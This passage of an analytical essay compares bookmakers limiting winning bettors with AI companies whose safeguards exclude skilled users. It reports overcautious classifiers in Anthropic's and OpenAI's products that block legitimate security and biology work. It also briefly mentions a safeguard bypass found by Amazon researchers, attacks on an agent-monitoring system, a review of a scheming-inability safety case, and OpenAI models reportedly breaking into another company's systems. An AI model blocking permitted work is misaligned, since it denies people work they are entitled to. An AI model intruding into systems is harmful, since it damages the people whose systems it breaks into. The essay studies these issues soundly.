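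Visible fallbacks let users complain about particular mistakes. Vaughan (2026) listed such complaints from Codex users up to July. One user said that the GPT-5.6 classifiers had made the Codex app "operationally unusable" for blue-team work (defending systems against attack). Others described interruptions to routine system administration or to authorized defensive work on their own code.

Vaughan concluded that the people affected were disproportionately security professionals, infrastructure engineers and others whose work uses similar vocabulary. That is plausible, but a list of complaints can't establish it, because it doesn't show how many such people used Codex without trouble. Some of the complaints also had little to do with security. In April, one user was flagged while reorganizing user interface code, and another while preparing an entry for a machine-learning competition.

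Anthropic's users had similar problems before Fable 5. SC Media's *Anthropic’s Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints* counted more than 30 reports in April 2026 about the company's coding tool. People said the safeguards had blocked teaching material on cybersecurity and work on the structure of biological molecules. Some customers Anthropic had already approved for security work said its system failed to recognize their exemptions.

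Fable 5's filters were broader still, and at launch they sent most requests about biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8, an older model. A writer for Understanding AI asked "What is protein?" and got a response from the older model, although the same question worked normally a couple of days later. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, praised the model but called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

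When Anthropic launched the model, it said the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests and that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure covers all sessions with any fallback, whether the requests were harmless or harmful, so it is not a false-positive rate. Anthropic published no figure that separates harmless requests from harmful ones.

An average over all users is also a poor measure of how often experts are affected. If security professionals account for 2% of sessions, all their sessions could trigger a fallback and the overall rate would still be below 5%, as long as no more than about 3% of other sessions did. A separate rate for security professionals would be much more informative. The company may not know users' jobs, but it could sample flagged sessions and check how many involved ordinary defensive work.

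Even a very accurate classifier will mostly flag innocent people if attacks are rare. Suppose one session in 10,000 is a real cyberattack attempt, and the classifier catches 99% of those but flags 1% of harmless sessions. In a million sessions, it catches 99 attacks and flags 9,999 harmless sessions, so about 99% of its flags are mistakes. A company worried about a serious cyberattack may still find that error rate worth accepting.

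Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", a range of requests that the company knows are probably harmless but blocks anyway to reduce the chance that a dangerous one gets through. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, choosing to block more harmless requests. Some of the blocks that users call false positives are therefore intentional, and better training of the classifier would not remove them unless the company also narrowed the margin.

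A company can narrow a filter after release, as Anthropic did with the biology classifier for Fable 5. Anthropic wrote that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months. After the release, it rewrote the rules that tell the classifier what to allow and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment on the changes. The people most affected by a broad filter are presumably also best able to say what it should allow.

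The split between restricted and unrestricted versions has continued. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, released in September, again describes a general version with extra safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, and a Mythos version.

### What one outside finding cost Anthropic

Researchers at Amazon found a way past the cybersecurity safeguards in Anthropic's Fable 5, and the US government learned of their report. On June 12 the government barred foreign nationals, including those who worked for Anthropic, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone, three days after releasing Fable 5. The government lifted the order on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

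The Amazon report may not have been the only cause. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* mentions a call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, and concerns about Chinese access to Mythos. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* cites reports that warnings about Amazon's finding led to the decision. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* that the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern.

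Anthropic argued that the finding was minor. Its tests showed that weaker models, including some from competitors, could find the same software flaws. It objected to recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people over a narrow weakness, and said the same standard would stop nearly all new releases across the industry. The company had an interest in this conclusion, but some outside experts agreed with at least part of it. Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's head of security, told Axios that the findings did not appear unique to Anthropic's models. Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter he organized, which asked the government to reverse the order.

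The finding, whatever its technical importance, preceded a loss of about 19 days' access to the company's newest models. The revenue from an ordinary subscription could not offset that loss, so a company that considered only this risk might exclude people on very slight suspicion, as with Uber's inspectors.

Excluding individual experts would have done little to prevent this. Amazon was Anthropic's partner rather than an anonymous subscriber, and it could study the model with its own researchers. The episode also gives Anthropic a reason to want skilled people to look for weaknesses, as long as they report their findings to the company before anyone else acts on them. When Anthropic restored Fable 5, it announced a program for security researchers to submit ways around its safeguards. It also proposed a shared scale for judging how serious such findings are, so that a minor one would be less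 likely to cause another shutdown.

After Amazon's researchers exposed a weakness in Anthropic's filter, the fix made the product worse for some skilled users who had nothing to do with the discovery. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine programming. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, had already said that any fix would make the model less useful to defenders. This can happen even if a company doesn't want to lose its security experts.

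### Preventing misuse or avoiding scrutiny

The fallbacks for cybersecurity and biology look much more like ordinary safeguards whose targets happen to resemble experts than like attempts to protect the product from people likely to expose its faults. The models have abilities that criminals would want, and the classifiers react to dangerous subjects whether or not the user has ever criticized the company. Both companies also offer verified professionals fuller access, which they would be unlikely to do if they wanted to keep experts away.

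The hidden limits on frontier development are harder to judge. They applied to AI researchers, who are among the people best able to evaluate a model, and they would have made independent measurements misleading. The revised system card still calls them "competitive use safeguards" in a heading. But competition with other developers is a different motive from fear of criticism, and a company trying to avoid criticism would probably not have described the limits in a public document. The most likely explanation is that Anthropic was concerned about safety, did not want to help rivals, and underestimated the damage this would do to outside research.

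Researchers could test these readings by comparing people who have published faults in a company's models with people who have not, where both groups send the same requests from accounts with similar histories. Under the misuse reading, the safeguards should flag both groups equally often. Companies' decisions on verified access allow a similar comparison. If a company turned down known critics more often than equally qualified people who had not criticized it, the risk of misuse would be a poor explanation for the difference.

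Researchers could also vary the request. Asking for help to measure how often a chatbot gives wrong tax advice carries little risk of misuse but could embarrass the chatbot's maker. If such a request triggered a fallback more often than an equally technical question about tax software, that would support the view that scrutiny triggers fallbacks.

Blocking harmless work isn't enough by itself to support the claim that a company restricts expert users to avoid bad publicity, because any safety margin blocks some harmless work by design. Internal records would help most, as they did with Meta's ad library, because they would show whether the staff who set the thresholds were discussing attacks or bad publicity.

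On either reading, these restrictions are company rules rather than something a model learned, because people at both companies chose the restricted subjects and decided what happens after a flag. The classifiers that enforce them are closer to tuned systems, since staff adjust them to catch more misuse or flag fewer harmless requests. Nothing published about them suggests that a classifier's score improves when a skilled user leaves.

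The fallbacks make a learned policy harder to find. To rule them out, a test for learned exclusion should use subjects that no known restriction covers and record which model gave each answer. Those precautions still would not have revealed limits like the ones Anthropic first planned for Fable 5, because the model's name would have stayed the same.

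## What is lost when skilled users are removed

Excluding skilled users also limits what a company can learn about its own product. The company records a fault only if someone who can notice it still has access and reports it. The records are therefore a selected sample of the faults, and the company can't tell from them how many are missing.

Many people who notice a fault never report it to the company. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting flaws in AI products and found that only three accepted anonymous reports. Many of the researchers they spoke to didn't know which channels existed. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that researchers who probe models also risk losing access or being threatened with legal action.

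Bookmakers can also exclude people who test them. In *I Investigated the Online Sports Betting Industry. DraftKings Shut Down My Account*, Pearson (2026) describes betting like a problem gambler for ten weeks to test the company's safeguards for the news organization ProPublica. About a month after he published his findings, DraftKings closed his account and gave no reason. He had lost money and had not bet for months, so the company had no winnings to fear from him. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that it was reacting to the article. Either way, he can't use that account to check whether the safeguards have improved.

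### How long a fault stays hidden

Suppose each user has some chance *p* of finding and reporting a particular fault in a given month. If users act independently, the chance that all of them miss it is the product of their individual chances of missing it. The chance that at least one person reports it is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ).

Take a chatbot with 100 skilled users, who each have a 1% chance of finding the fault in a month, and 100,000 ordinary users, who each have a one-in-a-million chance. The monthly chance of discovery is 1 − 0.99^100 × 0.999999^100,000, or 67%. It drops sharply as the skilled users go:

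| Skilled users remaining | Monthly chance of discovery | Average wait | Chance the fault is still hidden after six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 67% | 1.5 months | 0.1% |
| 10 | 18% | 5.5 months | 30% |
| 0 | 10% | 10.5 months | 55% |

If 90,000 ordinary users left instead, the monthly chance would fall only from 67% to 64%. The company would certainly notice losing 90% of its users, but it could easily overlook losing 90 skilled people among 100,100 users, even though that would lower the monthly chance far more.

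The last row is optimistic for some faults. If only a tax lawyer could recognize a wrong answer about tax law, ordinary users have no chance of finding the fault, and nobody will find it once the lawyers are gone.

The example may also assume too much overlap between skilled users. In it, about 45% of the faults found in a month have two or more finders, so if one user left, another would often still find the same fault. Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023), in *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*, studied thousands of reports of security flaws in Firefox and in Chromium, the open-source project behind Google Chrome. Depending on the browser and the type of release, a second person independently reported only about 4% to 12% of the flaws. This is partly because some flaws were repaired before anyone else could find them. In Chromium's development releases,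 which had the lowest figure, the average repair took 12 days. Still, if outside testers of chatbots overlap as little as this, more is lost with each departure than the table suggests.

Some skilled users would exploit a fault instead of reporting it, and a company is better off without them. But a criminal has more reason than an academic to come back under another name, so exclusion may well remove more people who report faults than people who exploit them.

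### Why fewer reports don't mean fewer faults

The number of reports depends on two things:

expected reports = undiscovered faults × chance of discovering each one.

Suppose updates to the chatbot add 20 new faults a month, all as hard to find as the one above, and the company fixes each fault when somebody reports it. With all 100 skilled users, the chatbot has about 30 undiscovered faults at the start of each month, and users report 20 of them by the end. If 90 of the skilled users leave, the remaining users report only about five faults the next month. Managers might wrongly conclude that quality has improved dramatically.

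As undiscovered faults then build up, the remaining users find more of them. A year later the company is getting about 19 reports a month, almost the same as before, but the chatbot has about 103 undiscovered faults. So reports can fall without the chatbot improving, and a later return to normal doesn't show that the damage has gone away. Checking a random sample of answers would reveal the extra faults only if the checkers were skilled enough to recognize the errors.

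### Estimating how many faults remain

The overlap between the faults that different testers find gives some idea of how many faults nobody has found. This method, called capture–recapture, is best known for its use in counting wild animals. Biologists catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then check what share of a second catch is marked. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) credits Eick and colleagues with bringing the method to software, where each inspector's list of defects serves as a catch.

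Suppose one group of testers finds 80 faults in a chatbot. A second group, working separately, finds 60, including 24 of the first group's. The second group has found 30% of the faults on the first group's list. If it has also found 30% of all the faults, there must be about 200 in total:

80 × 60 / 24 = 200.

The two groups found 116 different faults between them, so about 84 remain. Chapman's version of the formula corrects for small numbers by adding one to each of the three counts and subtracting one from the result, which gives a total of 197 faults.

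This works only if a fault that one group finds is no more likely than any other to turn up in the second group's search. In practice some faults are much easier to find than others, and both groups find the easy ones. Suppose a chatbot really has 200 faults, 100 easy and 100 hard. Each group finds 60% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. Now suppose the company had excluded everyone able to find the hard ones before the test began:

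| | Everyone included | Finders of hard faults excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Faults found by each group | 70 | 60 |
| Faults found by both | 37 | 36 |
| Estimated total | 132 | 100 |
| Estimated number still hidden | 29 | 16 |
| True number still hidden | 97 | 116 |

The estimated number of hidden faults is already much too low when all testers are included. Excluding the best testers makes the chatbot look better, because the estimate falls by almost half while the true number rises.

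The estimate would instead be too high if the company asked outsiders to look only where its staff had not, because the two lists would hardly overlap. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* discusses a similar case, in which researchers counted citations by searching once for labels and once for names. Authors only need to use one or the other, so the searches overlapped less than independent searches would have.

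More elaborate models help somewhat. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) sorts them by whether they allow faults to differ in difficulty, testers to differ in ability, or both. They also need more data, and *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) puts the minimum for useful estimates at four inspectors. But no model can recover a type of fault that none of the remaining testers ever finds.

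A bad estimate can also look as precise as a good one. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tried the method on a different problem where the true count was known. AI systems carried out office tasks, three incomplete logs recorded their actions, and the method estimated how many actions all three had missed. When the simulated losses were random, the 95% confidence interval contained the true number about 95% of the time. When losses were a fifth higher for actions that one of the logs could never record, the interval contained the true number only 19% of the time (25% in a second run). The intervals were barely wider, so nobody could have spotted the problem from their width.

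### Selective labels

Machine-learning researchers study a closely related difficulty called the selective labels problem, in which an earlier decision determines whose outcomes are observed. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) works through the usual example, bail. The court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases him, so software that predicts such outcomes can learn only from released defendants.

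The data for judging a new system come from the decisions it is supposed to improve, a general difficulty that D'Amour (2025) describes in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*. Medicine has had a version of this problem for decades. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) describes verification bias, which arises when doctors give the definitive test for a disease only to certain patients and then use those patients to judge a quicker test's accuracy.

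A bookmaker that limits a customer loses two kinds of label. It never learns whether she would have won at full stakes, so it can't check whether it was right about her. It also loses the information her bets would have given it about its odds. In the bail example, only the first kind is lost, because a detained defendant would not have given the court information about other cases. An AI company that loses a skilled user mostly loses the second kind, which is her judgments of the chatbot's answers.

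The natural correction is to give more weight to the skilled users who remain. If 10 of the 100 are left, the company could count each of their reports ten times, but the result would be very noisy, and misleading if the ten stayed because they were easier to please. If none are left, there are no reports to weight. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) argues that standard corrections for biased samples often fail under selective labels, even when the data include everything that influenced the decision.

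They suggest using cases in which human experts consistently decide the same way. That seems reasonable for doctors who nearly always agree on a diagnosis. For a bookmaker it would be circular, because the bookmaker would be treating its traders' shared belief that a customer is skilled as proof that she is.

### Bettors who hide their skill

The bookmaker's records also get worse because some limited bettors keep betting. Edelstein (2025), in *The Better You Bet, The Sooner You're Gone*, says that some move to offshore firms, while others open several accounts or use "beards", people who place bets on their behalf. Beards usually take a share of the winnings. Bill Krackomberger, a well-known professional gambler interviewed in Yardbarker's *When Sharps are blunt*, prefers to find someone who already bets heavily and share that person's account, which online bookmakers forbid.

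Suppose a businessman stakes £10,000 a month and loses 8% of it, or £800. A professional adds £5,000 of bets through the same account and wins 5%, or £250. The account still loses £550 a month, so the bookmaker sees a valuable customer who is doing slightly better than usual.

Bettors also deliberately place poor bets on a new account to look like casual customers, which they call priming. In Bloomberg Businessweek's *Sports Betting Apps Are Even More Toxic Than You Thought* (2024), the professional bettor Rufus Peabody says he might spend a few weeks backing the Yankees just before each game. The practice seems common. Isaac Rose-Berman, another professional, says in the Yardbarker article that upwards of 90% of winning bettors try to look unskilled in some way, though this is only his impression.

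Priming is cheap compared with being limited. A bettor who primes an account with 20 bets of £50 loses £100 on average if the bookmaker keeps 10% of the money staked. With a 5% edge, he can expect to earn that back in four bets of £500, but he would need 400 bets if he were limited to £5 a bet.

Some professionals go further and imitate addiction. Rose-Berman, in *Why Professional Gamblers Act like Addicts*, mentions one who has a bot log in to his accounts every night between 2 and 4 a.m. Rose-Berman later added that most bookmakers probably don't target addicts on purpose. They look for customers who are likely to lose a lot, and many of those happen to be addicts. Pearson and Alcantara (2026), in *I Deliberately Bet Like a Problem Gambler. DraftKings Made Me a VIP*, show how convincing such an act can be. After Pearson had lost about $6,000 in three weeks, DraftKings made him a VIP and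 gave him a personal host.

Skilled bettors who disguise themselves contaminate the data a bookmaker would use to recognize skill. The customers it has recorded as skilled are mostly those who hid their skill poorly, and some of its apparent casual bettors and addicts are professionals. A tuned system that learns from these records will be best at catching careless winners. It may also become worse at spotting people who need help, since some of the behavior it associates with addiction is fake.

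The data also become a poor guide to what would happen under another policy. *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (2023) uses a game-theoretic model to show that when users adapt to a platform's algorithm, data gathered under that algorithm can't reliably predict their behavior in other contexts. If winning bettors pretend to be losers to avoid being limited, for example, a bookmaker can't learn from their accounts how they would bet without limits.

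Andrew Rhodes of the Gambling Commission said that multiple accounts undermine controls meant to prevent crime and protect customers (SBC News, *UKGC seeks fair spotlight on commercial restrictions*, 2025). In March 2026 the lower house of New York's legislature voted 142–0 for a bill that would ban betting through proxies (Dorson, *Legislative Roundup*, 2026). If such a ban works, bookmakers will have cleaner data about their remaining customers but even less information from skilled bettors.

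People who test AI systems have similar reasons not to identify themselves. An academic may prefer an account that isn't linked to her name because she worries about suspension or wants to see what ordinary users get. Anonymity makes her findings more useful to the public, because a company can't give her special treatment if it doesn't know who she is.

It makes the company's feedback data harder to interpret, though. Her test questions look like real demand, and her ratings count as an ordinary customer's. If she uses several accounts, her opinion counts several times, and the company can't easily ask her what she meant. Duplicate reports also distort capture–recapture estimates. In the example with 80 and 60 faults, suppose someone in the first group also reports ten of her finds through an account in the second. The second group's total rises to 70 and the overlap to 34, so the estimate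 falls from 200 faults to 165, although nobody has found or fixed any more faults. Nobody seems to have published figures on how much AI feedback comes from such accounts.

### Whether staff or software can replace outsiders

A company might reply that it can do without uninvited critics because it employs its own testers. This is true up to a point. If all 100 skilled users leave and the company hires ten full-time testers who each have a 10% chance of finding a given fault in a month, the chance that at least one of them finds it that month is 65%, slightly better than before.

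That calculation assumes the testers could find any fault. If a third of the faults involve subjects that none of the ten would think to examine, the average wait for those is still 10.5 months, and hiring ten more people with the same background wouldn't shorten it. So whether insiders can replace outsiders depends on how much their blind spots differ.

Outside users may find failures that a developer's own testers would miss. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that developers can't fully anticipate the risks of their own systems and are under pressure to release them quickly. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), a position paper, points out that internal red teams consist mostly of adult technical professionals, who look for the failures they can imagine. Such a team might never ask the questions a confused pensioner would.

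The best numbers on what outsiders contribute come from web browsers. In Atefi and colleagues' data, outsiders submitted 48% of the valid security reports for Chromium and 30% for Firefox, and they found significantly different types of flaws than the internal teams did. Outsiders may contribute less with chatbots, because users see only a chatbot's answers, whereas anyone can read the code of these browsers.

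Recent evidence on AI companies is more limited, but it supports the same conclusion. In March 2026 one employee of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks inside Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors the company's own AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the attacks revealed several previously unknown vulnerabilities. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, British and American government testers have also found safety problems that developers then fixed before release.

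Outsiders can find faults in a company's reasoning as well as in its software. Google DeepMind had argued that one of its models was not capable of scheming, or secretly working against its developers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) found "important gaps and shortcomings" in this argument, though the reviewers thought these reflected the state of the whole field.

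These outsiders were specialists working with a company's cooperation, and some had access that ordinary customers don't have. Their findings show that insiders miss things, but not that a company also needs uninvited critics. A company could reasonably argue that a few invited experts are more useful than a hundred anonymous critics. But the company then decides who looks for faults and, to a large extent, what they examine, so the faults they find are another selected sample. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) says that outside evaluations of leading AI developers typically happen when a developer agrees to them or pays for them.

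Automated red-teaming, in which software searches for weaknesses, is a stronger candidate to replace people. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) found that automated attempts succeeded more often than manual ones on most of the challenges it studied, though people sometimes did better when a challenge needed a creative approach. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that software should support human testers instead of replacing them, partly because the field has no standard definition of success. Both papers are from early 2025, before there were models as good at finding software flaws as Claude Mythos 5.

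Automation probably replaces outside testers best where a program can check the result, since an attack on a piece of software either works or doesn't. It is a less convincing replacement where the tester must already know the right answer. If the testing model makes the same mistake about a tax rule as the chatbot, it will mark the wrong answer as correct, and running it 100,000 times won't help. Charnock and colleagues also describe a practical limit. When METR and Redwood Research investigated how OpenAI's models had broken into another company's systems in the summer of 2026, they had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

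## Ways to keep skilled critics in the system

Company staff and software can't fully replace outside critics, so a company or regulator that wants faults found needs a way to keep them. The possible remedies act on different steps of exclusion. Some make restrictions visible or prohibit them. Others help a company tell a critic from a criminal, or give it a reason to keep the critic. Random exemptions and audits measure what exclusion has hidden.

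### Telling people that they are restricted, and why

Since June 1, 2026, bookmakers in Massachusetts have had to tell customers when limiting their bets. The regulation, printed in the Massachusetts Gaming Commission's *205 CMR 238.30 Redline*, requires "timely notice" with "a specific explanation" and the markets the limit covers. Dorson (2025), in *Massachusetts To Require Operators To Inform Patrons If, Why They Are Limited*, reports that the commission's staff had also drafted a version requiring notice alone. Both versions allow operators to limit any customer.

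*If You Get Limited In Massachusetts, You’ll Now Know Why* (Edelstein, 2026) describes the guidelines that the commissioners agreed when they passed the rule in February. "Timely" means within 48 hours. Each further cut needs its own notice, so a customer whose maximum falls from $75 to $50 and then to $25 should get two. The rule also covers limits imposed before it took effect, and operators must keep every notice for the regulator to audit. One operator had proposed telling customers that a limit was "due to a business decision", which Commissioner Paul Brodeur called "kind of offensive".

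Bettors began posting their notices online the day the rule took effect. The examples below come from Edelstein (2026), in *Bettors In Massachusetts Start Getting Letters On Why They’re Limited*, from Legal Sports Report's *MA Sports Betting Apps Notify Limited Bettors But Questions Remain*, and from Blockport's *Massachusetts requires sportsbooks to disclose betting limits*:

| Firm | Reason given for the limit |
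|---|---|
| DraftKings | "targeting perceived market inefficiency" |
| DraftKings | trying to exploit "potential latency" in live betting |
| Fanatics | behavior like that of "a network of restricted users" |
| FanDuel | "pricing inefficiencies and/or market timing" |
| BetMGM | betting on "low-volume or unusual markets" |

These reasons are more informative than "a business decision". In two of them, the firm comes close to admitting that the customer bet when its odds were wrong. But Edelstein noticed that two DraftKings letters contained the same garbled phrase, "indicative of indicative of", so the company was evidently using a template. Legal Sports Report points out that customers learn the general category of behavior but not which of their bets led to the limit. The Fanatics reason is especially hard to act on because it depends partly on what other people did.

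Operators had told the regulator that they limited most of these customers for breaking rules, not for winning. According to Straight to the Point's *Take It To The Limit*, several recipients denied doing what their notices described. People who post their notices are probably angrier than average and may not be truthful, so the posts can't settle the dispute. The regulator could get better evidence by counting the reasons given in all the notices that operators have to keep.

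DraftKings had argued that explanations would help people evade its controls. This is partly true, but a customer who bets from the stadium learns only that the firm has noticed. If a customer has never done so, she learns that the firm has made a mistake and can complain. The Massachusetts Gaming Commission requires operators to answer complaints in writing within ten business days, with specific reasons for any refusal. If she is still dissatisfied, she can go to the regulator, which can order a correction. It is less clear what the regulator would order, since operators may still limit whomever they like.

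A firm can also avoid giving the notice by closing the account. Blockport reports that several bettors said this had happened to them, but it does not name the bettors or the firms. A spokesperson for the regulator replied that the rule was about limits and did not address closures. The regulator said it would follow up if closures became a widespread substitute.

Firms that close accounts instead of explaining why they limited them could distort any later measurement of the rule's effect. The commission's chair, Jordan Maynard, suggested collecting the data again in 2026 to see whether the rule had "moved the needle", according to the Daily Hampshire Gazette. Suppose a firm has 100,000 accounts and limits 640 of them, the 0.64% that the state found in 2024. If it then closes 200 of the limited accounts, the share falls to 0.44%. The rule would appear to have reduced limiting by almost a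 third, though 200 people are worse off. A new survey should count closures too.

AI companies can notify users of restrictions more easily than bookmakers can, as Anthropic did when it made Fable 5's fallbacks visible. A useful notice would name the model that answered and the rule that caused the switch. But a company can only disclose restrictions it knows about, and it may not know that a model has learned by itself to give critics worse answers.

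### Promising not to sue or suspend testers

A safe harbor is a promise not to penalize researchers who test a system in good faith and follow stated rules. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues asked AI companies to make two such promises, one not to sue these researchers and one not to suspend their accounts.

The legal promise deals mainly with two American laws. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a company sue someone who uses its computers without authorization, and a section of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act lets it sue someone who gets around technical locks on copyrighted material. A company would promise not to use either law against good-faith researchers, and would waive any terms of service that forbid their tests. In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, leave other people's data alone, and keep the details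 of the flaws private for an agreed period, usually 90 days. A company can't promise immunity from prosecution, so the promise would not protect someone whose test was a crime.

The technical promise covers suspensions. A company would try not to penalize accounts for good-faith research, even if the research was against its interests. It would also offer appeals and restore wrongly suspended accounts. For someone who tests chatbots, this probably matters more than the legal promise, because a company can suspend an account easily and without going to court.

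Longpre and colleagues knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research, Midjourney most often. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity, so outsiders can't check how many cases there were or whether the companies had other reasons. The one case they describe involved their co-author Reid Southen, an artist who showed that Midjourney's image generator reproduced copyrighted work. Midjourney repeatedly suspended Southen's account without warning and gave no refunds, so the cost soon reached hundreds of dollars. It also blocked credit cards and email addresses, which made new accounts hard to open.

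The evidence that fear of suspension discourages research comes from informal conversations among the researchers and their colleagues. Some said they chose milder topics, such as harmful text instead of harmful images. These conversations probably understate the problem because, as the paper acknowledges, they leave out anyone who was too worried to start.

In March 2024, the seven companies in the study offered little protection:

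- Only Google and Inflection gave users any justification when they enforced their rules.
- Only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney appeared to have an appeals process.
- Where safe harbors existed, they mostly covered traditional security problems, such as breaking into someone's account. They did not cover getting a model to produce hate speech or misinformation.
- Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide who was acting in good faith.

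OpenAI extended its safe harbor to some research on model safety after reading a draft of the paper by Longpre and colleagues. This suggests that public proposals can work. But the discretion clause lets a company decide whether a critic who embarrassed it meant well, which could make a safe harbor nearly useless to her. Longpre and colleagues thought the most important condition of the legal promise was removing that clause.

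*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Longpre and another group of researchers, proposes a standard form for reporting flaws, disclosure programs that cover more than security, and a shared system for passing reports on to every company affected. The shared system matters because a trick that gets past one model's safeguards often works on others, so a researcher who tells only one company may leave the same flaw open in other companies' models.

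Safe harbors protect people from company rules but offer only weak protection from tuned systems and learned policies. A company could keep its promise not to suspend a researcher while its software sent her requests to a weaker model. It could also treat her account unusually well once it knew who she was, so her results would not reflect what other customers get. A safe harbor that people can invoke after doing their research is therefore better for research than one that requires them to register first.

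### Verifying professionals

Anthropic and OpenAI both let some professionals past their cybersecurity safeguards after checking who they are. This acts on the first step, recognition, by giving the company better information than the wording of a request. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has had three tiers since October:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
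|---|---|---|---|
| Work allowed | Analyzing malware, responding to attacks, confirming flaws | Authorized attacks on systems, writing exploits | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations | Organizations |
| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Individuals need a government photo ID and a paid plan. Higher tiers require much more. To get Red Team Access, a small security firm without a recognized accreditation must be at least a year old, employ at least two certified testers, and supply recent evidence of work for clients. Anthropic reviews every application for the top tier together with the US government.

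OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which began in February 2026, also starts by verifying identity. Verification doesn't guarantee normal service at either company. OpenAI rerouted at least one Codex customer who had already verified their identity, and Anthropic warns that approved users may still be blocked from doing work their tier allows.

Independent researchers can't get Red Team Access, however skilled they are. They can confirm that a software flaw is real, but writing a working exploit requires that higher tier. A university can apply as an organization, but a laboratory that studies how criminals use AI doesn't obviously fit any of the listed categories, which cover companies' own testing teams, security firms and government teams. Anthropic also says it considers an applicant's legal environment and is more cautious about organizations that mainly serve the military, intelligence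 agencies or the police.

These exclusions make sense as protection against misuse, because an organization can vouch for its staff and control their devices, and a third party can often confirm that the organization exists. But the exclusions also favor established firms over the kind of unaffiliated people who, in other fields, have found faults that established firms missed.

The program approves people to use Claude against other software, and it lifts only the cybersecurity safeguards. It doesn't help someone who wants to find out whether Claude gives dangerous medical advice or treats poorer users worse. Participants must also normally let Anthropic retain their data, so a critic who needs anonymity can't take part.

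### Whether a company can license its own critics

A company that approves testers can reject those who are likely to embarrass it. Nothing in the cybersecurity programs suggests that Anthropic or OpenAI does this, and their criteria mostly concern identity, security and type of work. However, Anthropic can withdraw access at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. Someone it turns down can reapply after seven days, but the application goes back to Anthropic.

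The arrangement seems acceptable for hacking, where the company has a strong interest in keeping criminals out and good testers rarely threaten it. It is much less acceptable for research on the company's own products, because the company has a reason to refuse licenses to people who might expose its weaknesses, just as a bookmaker would have a reason to refuse them to winning bettors.

Longpre and colleagues reported a strong impression among researchers that knowing someone at OpenAI helped them get into its access programs. They propose letting universities, nonprofits or a public body approve researchers instead. The AI company would give each of these organizations its own access key, and the organization would be responsible for any misuse through that key. Meta has used a similar arrangement, with the University of Michigan as the intermediary, to let researchers study its social media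 data.

This would make it harder to exclude a particular critic, but the company could still choose only friendly partners. Longpre and colleagues therefore suggested that an American public research program help choose the partners. A partner that is held responsible for misuse may also reject unusual projects out of caution, even if nobody at the AI company would have objected.

### Paying people who report faults

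A bug bounty is a reward for reporting a fault under stated rules. It changes the second step, because the company has decided in advance to pay for such reports. After the shutdown of Fable 5, Anthropic opened a program for researchers to submit ways around its safeguards, though the program may not pay for submissions.

In betting, the winnings already reward the person who finds an error. In 2025, a DraftKings employee wrongly marked the baseball player Nathan Lukes as not playing, which inflated the odds on some combined bets. Dorson describes one customer who placed 27 of these bets, staking $12,950 in total, and was due $934,147.83. DraftKings asked Massachusetts regulators to void the bets and offered to pay about $84,000 and return some of the stakes. The regulators refused, partly because some thought the company should have caught the error itself. New Jersey also refused a request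 about the same error, but Pennsylvania agreed to one.

No realistic bounty would have persuaded that customer to report the error instead of betting on it. A tax lawyer who catches a chatbot in a mistake has no comparable way to profit, so a modest payment might be enough. In the earlier example, 100 skilled users and 100,000 ordinary ones report about 20 faults a month. At $500 per fault, the company would pay about $10,000 a month. About nine tenths of that would go to the skilled users, an average of $91 each. That would reward someone for reporting a fault she came across while working, but not for spending days searching.

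Bounties also tend to reward faults that a company can easily verify. Checking whether an attack on a website works takes little expertise, but confirming that an answer about tax is wrong may require another tax lawyer. A company that pays only for security flaws will keep its security testers but give everyone else no new reason to stay.

The rules leave room for disputes even in ordinary computer security. Suppose a security firm's AI agents enter an AI company's business systems through another company's software and reach salary records. The AI company might say the firm had broken the rules of its bug bounty, while the firm might say it had followed normal research standards.

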